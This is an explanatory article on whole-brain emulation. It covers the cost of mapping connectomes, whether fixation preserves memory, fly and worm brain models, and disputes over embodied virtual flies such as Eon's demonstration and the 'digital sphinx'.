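The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses as of May 2024 was a sample of temporal cortex about half the size of a grain of rice, according to Health Tech World's *Google and Harvard researchers map fragment of human brain* (2024). Its volume is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain, and its images fill 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes). Viren Jain of Google told BetaNews that some of the "wires" wrapped themselves into giant knots, and that nobody knew why. Software that decides which fragments to join by how normal the result looks could make mistakes on rare shapes like these.

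Google Research estimates that a whole human brain could require a billion terabytes of data. This is in line with the sample's 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre, which would come to 1.7 billion terabytes for a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

For the labour and the money, the simplest method is to scale up by the number of neurons:

- The male fly took 44 person-years for 166,700 neurons. At the same rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 23 million person-years.
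- Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion.
- A mouse map for $100 million would cost $1.43 per neuron, and a human brain at that price would cost about $120 billion.

But neuron counts understate the task, because neurons in larger brains have longer branches, more synapses and more supporting tissue. Microscopes have to scan all the tissue, and software has to trace every branch in it. The male fly's nervous system has a tissue volume of 0.054 cubic millimetres, or about 320 cubic micrometres per neuron, compared with about 7,100 in a mouse brain and about 14,000 in a human brain. A human brain has about 516,000 times as many neurons as the fly but 22 million times the volume.

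| Starting point | Human brain, scaled by neurons | Human brain, scaled by volume |
|---|---|---|
| Male fly, 44 person-years of proofreading | 23 million person-years | 980 million person-years |
| Mouse with PATHFINDER, 3,600 person-years | 4.4 million person-years | 8.6 million person-years |
| Mouse for $100 million | $120 billion | $240 billion |

The mouse gives the better estimate, because its brain is built from similar cells and the two ways of scaling differ only by a factor of two. Even so, proofreading would take 8.6 million person-years, or almost nine years of work by a million people. If 20 electron microscopes can scan a mouse brain in five years, scanning a human brain in the same time would take 48,000.

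These sums assume that the cost per neuron or per cubic millimetre stays the same, which it probably won't. The cost per neuron has already fallen 165-fold since the worm was mapped. For a human map to cost $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent, less than a hundredth of the price hoped for in a mouse. Automated proofreading could make that reduction possible, because computers can work on many pieces of tissue at once and would remove most of the cost of human labour.

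At the Foresight workshop in 2023, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome was far more optimistic. He argued that every synapse in a human brain could be scanned within a year for less than $100 million. Asimov Press later gave $100 million as the price for a mouse, whose brain is over 2,000 times smaller. McIntyre expected AI to learn the "structural language" of the brain from scans, much as language models learn from text. That might reduce the cost of tracing, but the microscopes would still have to scan the same amount of tissue.

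### Whether memories survive fixation

A perfect map would be of little use if fixation had destroyed what the person's memories and skills depend on. The evidence that memories and skills survive fixation is indirect.

For some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Patients generally wake up with their long-term memories intact, so these memories must depend on something more lasting than electrical activity. Many neuroscientists think they depend largely on which neurons connect and how strongly. Chemical fixation preserves at least the visible part of this structure well. In 2018, a team led by McIntyre won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for a pig's brain that it had fixed with glutaraldehyde and then stored at a very low temperature. Electron microscope images of samples from the brain showed intact synapses and traceable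 connections.

However, a brain can look well preserved and still have lost something important. For instance, fixation shrinks the fluid-filled spaces between cells, and small molecules can wash out. The experiment required killing the pig, so nobody could test whether it still remembered anything.

Fly connectomes do not settle the matter either. Berg and colleagues found that most of the wiring is stable from one fly to another, so the maps are reliable, but most of what they contain is common to the species. Finding the traces that experience leaves in an individual's wiring was still a task for future research. Januszewski and Jain report that researchers have combined a connectome from the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish with other data to build a detailed model of how a circuit there learns. This is good evidence that wiring helps explain learning, but the model describes how the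 circuit learns in general, not what one fish remembered.

A more direct test would be to teach some animals one thing and others another, fix and map their brains, and ask researchers who had not seen the training to work out from the maps which animal had learned what. Participants in the Foresight workshop proposed a similar experiment, which would find the simplest set of neurons that holds a memory, copy it and check whether the copy had the memory too. The proposal won second prize, a $2,000 grant to write a full plan.

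Success in such a test would show that fixation preserves at least one kind of memory. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the scan might have lost a memory that the tissue preserved, or the map might contain the memory in a form that nobody can read yet.

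## Copying a specific brain: turning the map into a working model

Engineers with a complete wiring map still need a rule for how each neuron turns the signals it receives into the signals it sends. They also need a value for every parameter in that rule, and the map supplies only some of these values.

### One neuron, step by step

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of a whole fruit fly brain from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Two equations describe each neuron:

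dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

- v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane in millivolts (mV), and dv/dt is how fast it changes.
- V_rest is the voltage at rest, −52 mV.
- g is the input from other neurons, also in millivolts.
- T is 20 milliseconds and sets how slowly the neuron loses charge.
- τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades.

When an upstream neuron fires, the downstream neuron's input, g, changes 1.8 milliseconds later. The size of the change is 0.275 mV times the number of synapses between the two cells. The change is positive if the upstream neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. If the downstream neuron's voltage, v, reaches −45 mV, it fires. Then v returns to −52 mV, g returns to zero, and the neuron cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

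Suppose excitatory neurons that together make 200 synapses onto a resting neuron all fire at once. The input g jumps to 200 × 0.275 = 55 mV. In each one-millisecond step, the voltage changes by a twentieth of the difference between g and the voltage's height above rest, and g loses a fifth of its value. The first step therefore raises the voltage by 55/20 = 2.75 mV.

| Milliseconds after the input arrives | Input g | Voltage v |
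|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 mV | −52.0 mV |
| 1 | 44.0 mV | −49.3 mV |
| 2 | 35.2 mV | −47.2 mV |
| 3 | 28.2 mV | −45.7 mV |
| 4 | Returns to 0 | Passes −45 mV, so the neuron fires |

If only 100 excitatory synapses were active, the voltage would rise by less than 5 mV and then fall back. Inhibition matters just as much, because 50 inhibitory synapses active at the same moment as the 200 excitatory ones would cancel a quarter of the input and keep the neuron from firing.

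### What the wiring map does not supply

The example used the number of synapses, which comes from the map, and several values that must come from elsewhere. The table lists the main information missing from the map. Gap junctions are direct electrical connections between cells. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how neurons and synapses respond.

| Missing information | How researchers can get it | What the fly brain model assumes |
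|---|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | Count synapses, or stimulate one neuron and record from another | All synapses are equally strong |
| Sign (whether it excites or inhibits) | Predict the chemical it releases from images, and check the receiving cell's receptors | A neuron has the same effect on all its targets |
| Ion channels | Inject current into a cell and record its voltage | All neurons have the same electrical properties |
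| Neuromodulators | Find which cells release them and which have receptors for them | They have no special effect |
| Gap junctions | Look for them in sharper images, or record from pairs of cells | There are none |
| Learning rules | Measure how synapses change after activity | Synapses never change |
| Current state | Record from a living animal | Every neuron is silent until stimulated |

Shiu and colleagues took almost all their electrical values from earlier experiments and models, but they chose the 0.275 mV value so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding neuron fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. When they raised or lowered this value by 30 percent and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, the model's accuracy fell only slightly.

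Whether a synapse excites or inhibits is harder to determine. Software predicts which chemical each synapse releases, and the team classed a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate. But about 24 percent of fly neurons use glutamate, which can either excite or inhibit. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer inhibited feeding in the model.

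Expansion microscopy could fill some of these gaps by labelling receptors and channels. But a scan of dead tissue cannot show learning as it happens, so researchers have to work out the rules of learning from living brains.

### A whole fly brain

Shiu and colleagues modelled 127,400 neurons and tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. In the model, firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second activated MN9 in every run. After the team shuffled the connection strengths, the same firing activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs.

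Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded in the model, and eight of them activated MN9. The model did less well at identifying the neurons that feeding depends on. A fly needs five of the ten types for a normal response to sugar, but when those five were silenced one at a time in the model, only three cut MN9's firing by more than 20 percent.

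For a broader test, the team used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can switch them on or off. They activated 106 cell types one at a time and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. Of the 95 types predicted to cause no movement, 4 caused it.

The model also made surprising predictions that proved correct. One group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, had seemed to attract flies to mild salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this. The model worked for grooming too. Recordings confirmed its prediction that one group of touch sensors in the antennae would barely activate a particular neuron, despite connecting to it directly through 78 synapses.

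The team's often-quoted accuracy of 91 percent refers to 164 predictions, such as whether a cell type responds to a taste or moves the proboscis. It does not mean that the model reproduces 91 percent of a fly's behaviour or brain activity. Most of the predictions, 106 of them, were for the optogenetic test, and these were fairly easy because only 14 of the cell types moved the proboscis. Predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87 percent, compared with the model's 95. On the other 58 predictions, the model's accuracy was 84 percent.

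A cell type called Phantom triggers proboscis extension in real flies but not in the model. Phantom probably works by inhibiting a second inhibitory neuron, which frees a third neuron to fire. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing. The model also fails on a cell type called Usnea, which appears to rely on neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release as signals and that the model leaves out. When the team blocked a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, feeding suffered just as it did when they silenced the cells.

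These results are impressive for such a simple model, but they cover little of the brain. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons. The map came from one fly and the experiments used others, so the model's success shows that it captures wiring that flies share. The experiments did not test whether the model would behave like the particular fly that the researchers scanned.

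### A visual system that learned its missing numbers

Training can supply some of the values a map lacks. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections in the part of a fly's brain that detects movement. Most neurons there respond with gradual changes in voltage, so the model has no spikes.

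The team sorted the neurons into 64 types and assumed that all neurons of a type behave alike. This left 734 unknown numbers: a resting voltage and a response speed for each type, and a strength for each kind of connection between types. Without the map, the model would have had well over a million unknowns. The team then fed the model video clips and adjusted the 734 numbers until a second, small network could estimate from the model's activity how the image was moving. The training used no recordings of neural activity from flies.

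The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with 26 earlier studies of real neurons. Some cells respond more to an increase in light and others to a decrease. Together, the versions predicted this preference correctly for all 32 cell types that had been tested, and the best single version did so for 30. They also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells are the neurons that detect the direction of movement. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the model still predicted the light and dark preferences well but predicted directions poorly.

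This is strong evidence that a map contains a lot of information about how a circuit works. But the method requires researchers to know what the circuit is for, so it is closer to learning from how the brain is organised than to Hanson's plan of copying it without understanding it. Detecting movement is easy to state as a training task, but nobody could write a similar task for every region of a human brain.

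### Why the same behaviour can have different causes

Some of the 50 trained versions had neurons that worked in opposite ways, even though their wiring was identical and their performance almost the same. In real flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward movement. One group of versions got this right, with an average error of 5.297 on the training task. In a second group, T4c responded to downward movement, and the average error was 5.316, less than half a percent higher. One measurement of T4c in a living fly is enough to reject the second group, and it also settles how two other cell types respond.

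A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a neuron receives 200 excitatory and 100 inhibitory synapses, which are always active together.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each excitatory synapse | 0.30 mV | 0.50 mV |
| Strength of each inhibitory synapse | 0.05 mV | 0.45 mV |
| Total input | 60 − 5 = 55 mV | 100 − 45 = 55 mV |
| Time until the neuron fires | 4 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds |
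| Time with the inhibitory neurons silenced | 4 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |

If the inputs always fired together, researchers could distinguish the two settings by silencing the inhibitory neurons once, but not by recording this neuron for a year.

Real animals vary in this way. Eve Marder studies a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs. She reported at the 27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (2018) that many properties important to the rhythm differ two- to sixfold between animals, even though every animal's rhythm is healthy. Extreme conditions, such as very high temperatures, disrupt the rhythm and expose the differences. Model circuits can vary similarly. In one set from *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, the neurons in every circuit fired in the same order, but 7 of the 15 adjustable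 numbers varied across more than 94 percent of their permitted range.

More recording can help if it covers the right neurons. The theoretical study *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* found that a wiring map is often not enough to determine a network's activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. Its networks were artificial, so real neurons may need more recordings. A model that matches ordinary activity can still fail to predict how the circuit responds to a disturbance. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested fitted models against experiments that used light to disturb neurons in mice, and found that some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, can improve the predictions.

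Unmeasured values can distort tests of whether the wiring matters. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that researchers often tune a model until the real wiring works and then give shuffled wiring the same settings, which favours the real wiring. Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test has this weakness because they set the synapse strength using the real wiring.

Liu modelled the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain that learns to link smells with reward or punishment. With the real wiring for one set of connections, the model remembered smells 9 percentage points more accurately than with a shuffled version, even when Liu tuned each version separately. When Liu allowed only settings that agree with measurements from flies, the real wiring did worse than the shuffled version by the same margin. With the mix of active cells that brain imaging suggests, the model with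 the real wiring did not learn at all. Flies do learn, so the model must be wrong. Other findings held in every comparison, including the benefit of separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment.

A human brain is hard to copy because nobody can switch all its neurons on and off one by one while it is alive, and the scan destroys it. Surgeons sometimes remove small pieces of living human cortex, which researchers can keep alive for a while and test, but these pieces come from only a few regions. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to measure everything in small animals first, learn how structure and molecules determine function, and apply that knowledge to larger brains. This would work only if that relationship is similar enough across species.

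### The worm

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, is the obvious place to start. Researchers published its connectome in 1986 after 15 years of work. A computer could easily run 302 model neurons, but nobody has made a full emulation of the worm.

The first map combined data from five worms, including a larva and a male, so it did not describe any individual. It listed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions. Researchers have since mapped individual worms, but better maps have not solved the other problems.

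Researchers think most of the worm's neurons don't spike, so the integrate-and-fire model fits them poorly. They have directly recorded the electrical behaviour of only a few of its ion channels and have to infer that of others from related channels in other species. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors. Some neuropeptides act within seconds and others over hours, and they can carry signals between neurons with no synapse between them.

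Recordings of the worm's neural activity are also limited. One large study followed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each. It tracked around 150 neurons, half the total, and took fewer than two readings a second. No large set of recordings covers 90 percent of the neurons.

Signals in the worm's head often travel differently from what the wiring predicts, because some of them pass outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues showed this by activating neurons one after another with light and recording how the others responded. Randi's team measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all possible pairs if each direction is counted separately.

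Worm models reproduce some behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated body crawl. By 2018, its simulated neurons could drive the body but did not yet receive sensory feedback from it. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, includes that feedback and reproduces the worm's zigzag path and simple responses to stimuli. Simeon and colleagues instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the next moment of neural activity. Their networks are simulations rather than emulations because they don't contain the worm's wiring. None of these models can do everything a real worm does, such as learning to avoid the smell of food that made it ill.

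Sceptics are right that the worm shows a connectome is not enough. The delay since 1986 is weaker evidence that emulation itself is impossible, because researchers could not control worm neurons with light until 2005, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. It would be a much fairer test if a well-funded team measured wiring, activity, molecules and responses to disturbance in the same worms, which nobody has done.

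### Whether the remaining parts are harder to model

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson saw no reason why the remaining parts of neurons would be harder to model than the first ones. The fly models support him in one respect. Two simple equations, with the same electrical values for every neuron, were enough to predict much of a feeding circuit. Lappalainen and colleagues also merged the four T4 cell subtypes into one, and the four T5 subtypes into another, without making the predictions worse.

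But when they merged the cell types into just three groups, excitatory, inhibitory and mixed, the predictions became about as poor as those with random settings. Differences between cell types therefore matter and have to be measured, and the male fly has more than 11,000 identifiable types.

The later parts will probably also be harder, because researchers began with the easy ones. Spikes and fast synapses act quickly and locally, and an electrode can record them. A neuropeptide may drift past many cells, act for hours and affect different receptors differently. Hanson argued that each unit responds only to its surroundings. This is still true of a neuron bathed in neuropeptides, but the model then has to include those surroundings as well.

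Blue Brain, which Hanson cited as progress, shows how slowly the details came. In 2015, about nine years after its model of 10,000 neurons, it published a much more careful model of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. Its researchers had recorded from a sample of cells and used rules to infer most of the wiring. The model reproduced some patterns of activity seen in real tissue but contained none of a rat's knowledge.

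Blue Brain's founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a model of a human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013, the European Union began the Human Brain Project under his leadership, with a planned budget of over a billion euros. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its management and narrow focus. The project replaced its leaders and put more effort into shared data, software and computing for neuroscience. It ended in 2023 without a working model of a human brain.

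Neither project tried to scan and copy one individual, so they don't show that copying is impossible, but they are much better evidence against short timetables. Hanson was probably right that most neurons can be modeled without exotic equations, but he underestimated how much work it takes to find the right parameter values. For neuromodulators, researchers don't yet agree on the equations either.

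### Mandelbaum's objection

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks the missing chemistry undermines the whole case for emulation. In *Everything and More* (2022), he says the idea attracts people because engineers could copy a mind without understanding it, which he takes to mean that the connectome would be enough. But drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing the connectome, and hormones and neuromodulators also affect mood and aggression. If brains with the same wiring can be in such different psychological states, wiring alone cannot determine a mind.

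Mandelbaum sees two ways to respond. A defender of emulation can still hold that what matters is the job each part does, but say the important parts are smaller than neurons. The copy then needs far more data, perhaps down to individual molecules, and emulation loses its advantage over other routes to human-level AI. The other response is to accept that consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, so no computer model could have it.

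The philosopher Ned Block defends this biological theory partly with an experiment. People who briefly see twelve letters feel that they saw all of them but can name only three or four. Block concludes that experience contains more than a person can report or use, which would count against theories that define consciousness by what the brain does with information. Mandelbaum claims only that the theory remains a serious possibility, not that Block is right.

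Mandelbaum argues that a copy might need to be conscious to be useful. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy that felt nothing might want nothing, and then it would not do any work. Its owners could not easily fix this, because they would not understand how it works.

The best reply to the first part is that serious proposals require more than a connectome. Hanson wanted the internal state of each unit as early as 1994. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap included levels of detail down to single molecules, and the criteria of Zanichelli and colleagues include cell types and neuromodulation. Besides the wiring map, a model might need only the concentrations of some dozens of chemicals in each small region and the receptors on each type of cell, which is far less than a copy of every molecule. Experiments will have to show whether that is enough.

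Mandelbaum's argument about motivation is even weaker for a robot. Thirst makes a person reach for a glass through a chain of physical causes in the brain and body. A faithful emulation would reproduce the brain's part of that chain. Given suitable signals from a body, it would also reach for the glass, whether or not it felt thirsty. If the biological theory is true, the copy might have no experiences. That would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to survive as an emulation, but the copy could still do household tasks such as washing dishes.

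Despite this reply, his point about the computing required still holds. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modelling small molecules as well as electrical activity takes a thousand times as much computing as modelling electrical activity alone. The model would also need data on the missing chemistry, and electron microscopes record very little of it.

### How to tell whether an emulation works

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a "minimal brain emulation" if it reaches the required level on all seven of their scales. The table shows the two ends of each scale and roughly where Shiu and colleagues' fly brain model falls.

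| Scale | Least like a brain | Most like a brain | Fly brain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Complete and verified | Mapped from one fly |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Those of the whole body | About the whole brain |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including non-neurons | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Changes in connections | None | Connections strengthen, grow and disappear | None |
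| Neuron model | Units without spikes | Neurons with several compartments | Single points that spike |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several systems that affect one another | None |
| Timing | No time, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds | Single spikes |

A model could meet all of these criteria and still be wrong, because they concern what it contains. The Asimov Press essay lists similar essentials, including hormones or other modulators and wiring that changes with activity. No existing model has all of them, according to the essay. The fly model lacks both modulators and wiring that changes with activity.

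Accuracy needs separate tests. A model should predict recordings not used to tune it, as well as the effects of silencing or activating untried combinations of neurons. Its score should always appear beside that of a simple guess, since guessing "no movement" every time would have scored 87 percent in the fly experiment. The model should also learn. A copied worm should come to avoid a harmful smell after about as many bad experiences as a real one, and a copied person should be able to learn a new trade over months.

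An emulation of an individual has to pass a harder test because it must resemble that individual more than it resembles others of the same species. For an animal, researchers could record its habits and train it on a task before the scan, then check whether the copy has the same habits and remembers the task. A person could write down private memories and seal them before death. Researchers would then ask the copy, a close relative, and a language model trained on the person's diary the same questions about those memories. If the copy did no better than the other two, its builders would have little reason to think they had copied that person.

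## Connecting a copied brain to a body

A brain model cannot wash a glass until engineers connect it to a body. The connection is a loop that repeats many times a second:

1. Software turns sensor readings into activity in particular sensory neurons. If a fingertip sensor registers a slip, the model's touch fibres for that fingertip fire.
2. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads over the next few milliseconds.
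3. Software reads the model's output neurons and converts their firing into motor commands.
4. The body moves, which changes the sensor readings.

A wiring map doesn't specify how many spikes a given pressure should cause or how much torque a given firing rate should produce, so somebody has to decide both.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off itself and then began to eat. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company built it, mostly from published parts. The brain was Shiu and colleagues' model, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The body was NeuroMechFly, which other researchers had based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. It has 87 joints, and a physics program calculates the forces on them.

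The brain model calculated its response to sensory input, the body moved for 15 milliseconds, and the two exchanged signals again. A walking fly takes about 11 strides a second, so this allows about six exchanges per stride. A flying fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, or three times between exchanges. Eon acknowledges that exchanging signals every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

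Sugar on the fly's legs or mouthparts activated taste neurons, and virtual dust activated touch neurons in the antennae. Eon also fed in activity from Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but it had little influence on the fly's behavior, and the company calls it somewhat "decorative".

For output, Eon relied mainly on descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of the spinal cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of them. Eon chose a few by hand, along with motor neurons for the mouthparts.

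| Neurons | Command to the virtual body |
|---|---|
| oDN1 | Walk forward |
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Turn |
| Antennal descending neurons | Clean the antennae |
| MN9, a motor neuron | Feed |

None of these commands specifies which leg to lift. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. In a living fly, the nerve cord handles much of this leg control, but Eon's map covered only the brain. The company compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

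### The claim of an uploaded fly

Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. A couple of days later, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, rejected the claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argued that a body already programmed to walk and groom can make almost any signal look like behaviour, even random output. The virtual world may also have left only one sensible action at each moment. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar and otherwise walk towards the food could produce much the same video.

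The objection is right about the video, which adds almost no evidence for the brain model because it doesn't show the model doing anything that the script could not. The better evidence is that the model had predicted the results of experiments on real flies before anyone gave it a body.

Eon concedes much of this in its list of limits. The neurons are highly simplified, and hunger, arousal, hormones and learning are largely missing. The fly has few senses and behaviours, and Eon set the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily. The company wrote that nobody should take the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Philip Shiu, who built the original brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system was not a full copy of a fly, and preferred to call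 it a "digital twin" or an embodied model.

Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute by swapping in a different brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that Eon had published the code for the brain model but not the code that connected it to the body.

### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a fly's virtual body to the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs. The result, which the team called a "digital sphinx", showed that a walking body can reveal little about the brain that drives it.

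The fly body's 148 sensor signals went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into torques for 42 leg actuators. The team trained only this network, by rewarding it when the legs moved like those of a real fly. The sphinx walked realistically, even though a worm has no circuits for walking. The trained network had learned to extract useful patterns from whatever activity the worm's neurons produced.

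The Transmitter reported that Eon had also used reinforcement learning, a form of reward-based training. Eon's own account instead describes controllers trained by imitation and links chosen by hand. The sphinx therefore does not replicate Eon's method exactly, but in both cases the parts between brain and body could produce most of the behavior.

Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory concluded that researchers should check whether a randomly connected brain can produce the same behaviour. Many later demonstrations would probably fail such a test. After the release of the male fly map, which includes the nerve cord, enthusiasts posted videos of fly connectomes playing computer games and controlling a robot. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of these demonstrations did not run the full loop from senses to movement. The creator of one game-playing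 fly said that it could play only the one music track it had learned, so it was hardly using visual input.

### When the controls mislead

Comparing a model with a random brain is a useful test, but the model can pass it for the wrong reason. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) controlled a virtual fly using a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with no trained parts. The virtual fly had to find 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas. It reached 95 percent of them with the real wiring and 18 percent with rewired connections. The team also recorded the leg commands from runs with the real wiring, then replayed them with the senses disconnected and the fly's starting position slightly rotated. In these replays, the fly reached only 2 percent of the sources.

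The fly turned according to a hand-written rule that compared the odour on its left and right. The brain model contributed a single number to this rule, the "valence", which measured whether the neurons that favour approaching an odour were more active than those that favour avoiding it. Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the system in *The cyborg fly* to find out how much of the navigation came from the rule. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

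| Version | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Smell-learning region disabled | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, turning rule off | – | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, valence fixed at 1 | – | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring, valence fixed at 1 | – | 22.9 |
| Region disabled, valence fixed at 1 | – | 24.8 |

With the rule off, the real wiring did no better than a random walk. With the valence fixed, even a fly with shuffled wiring or a disabled brain region navigated well. The real wiring mattered in the first experiment because it produced a high valence, but it did not determine where the fly turned. Minnick and colleagues had acknowledged this limit, and their own similar test in a smaller arena gave much the same result. The replay still shows that the fly needed its senses, whichever part of the system steered it.

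Results also depend on how researchers shuffle a brain's wiring. Park (2026) found in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* that two standard shuffling methods sent over 10 percent of the output from the smell neurons straight to neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012 percent in the real fly. These shortcuts helped simulated animals find food, which gave the shuffled brains an advantage unrelated to the quality of their other wiring.

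The choice of measurement also matters. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies without any trained parts. Nine of 30 rewired versions of one circuit, and 14 of 30 of the other, were at least as rhythmic as the originals, so a regular leg rhythm is poor evidence of a faithful copy. But the real circuits alternated opposing muscles better than any rewired version did. They scored 0.31 and 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, while the best rewired versions scored 0.14 and 0.08. The result depends on the assumption that the chemical glutamate inhibits neurons in these circuits.

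### Training a network with a fly's wiring

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network wired like a fly's brain and trained to move a virtual fly. For walking, the network receives 1,253 numbers, including joint positions, two small camera images and the path the body should follow. A trained encoder compresses them and passes them to the sensory neurons. Signals spread along the mapped connections, and a trained decoder converts the output neurons' activity into 59 commands for the body.

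The network first learned to imitate an existing controller and then improved through practice. Training set the encoder, the decoder, a shared rule for updating every neuron's activity, and a list of values for each neuron, but it did not change the strengths of the connections. Three other networks went through the same training. The table shows the average error in the body's direction, in degrees.

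| Network | Walking straight at 3 cm/s | Turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Fly wiring, shuffled | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random wiring | 11.3 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary layered network | 7.2 | 13.9 |

This experiment includes the control that was missing from the sphinx, and the real wiring performed best. Each network was trained separately, so the comparison also avoids one bias that Liu measured in a model of the fly's visual system. When Liu rotated the wiring by 180 degrees but kept the settings from its original training, the model performed worse than one with scrambled wiring, although suitable settings would have made the rotated version almost as good as the original. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) likewise reports that a connectome's apparent advantage changed substantially when the comparison used a stricter shuffle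 and no inherited settings.

The fly's wiring therefore seems to help a network learn to walk, but the trained network may not work as a fly does. Its map has no nerve cord, so the decoder has to stand in for the whole cord. The network also treats glutamate as a chemical that excites neurons, whereas Shiu and colleagues' model assumes it inhibits them. For a robot builder, this work is closer to learning from the brain's organisation than to copying a brain, because the engineers borrow a wiring pattern and train the skill afterwards.

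### A stand-in for the spinal cord

A scan of only a person's brain would miss the spinal cord, which contains many of the circuits for reflexes and coordinating muscles. A fly's nervous system is organised similarly. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, most neurons that control a body part receive their strongest input from sensory neurons in that same part. Weaker long-range connections link these local loops with the brain.

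Copying the nerve cord as well may not be enough. Muñoz Arias ran two maps that include the cord, one from a female fly and one from a male, in virtual bodies. Pushing a leg joint triggered a reflex that resisted the push, and sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis. But neither fly could stand, and each tipped over when its six legs had to work together. In free flight, they tilted more than 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second. Engineered controllers fixed the walking and flying, which the brain model could then steer.

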